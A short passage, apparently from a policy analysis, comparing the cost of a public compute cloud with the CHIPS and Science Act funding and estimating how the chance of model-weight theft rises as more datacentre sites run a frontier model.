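A public cloud large enough for a frontier developer would be extremely expensive. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a major American effort to support chip manufacturing, committed $52.7 billion. Anthropic's full rent to SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month, would use up that sum in 17 months. Public compute is therefore a more realistic option for universities, safety researchers and small developers than for Anthropic.

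Every additional site that runs a model also gives thieves another place to attack. If each site again has an independent 5% chance of a theft in a year, adding a fifth site to four raises the chance of losing the weights at least once from about 18.5% to:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 22.6%

This risk stays the same if a developer replaces a rival's datacentre with an equally secure neutral one, but increases if the developer uses both. The developer can limit the increase by running its newest model at only a few well-protected sites and using the others for older models, but it would then depend more on the owners of those few sites.
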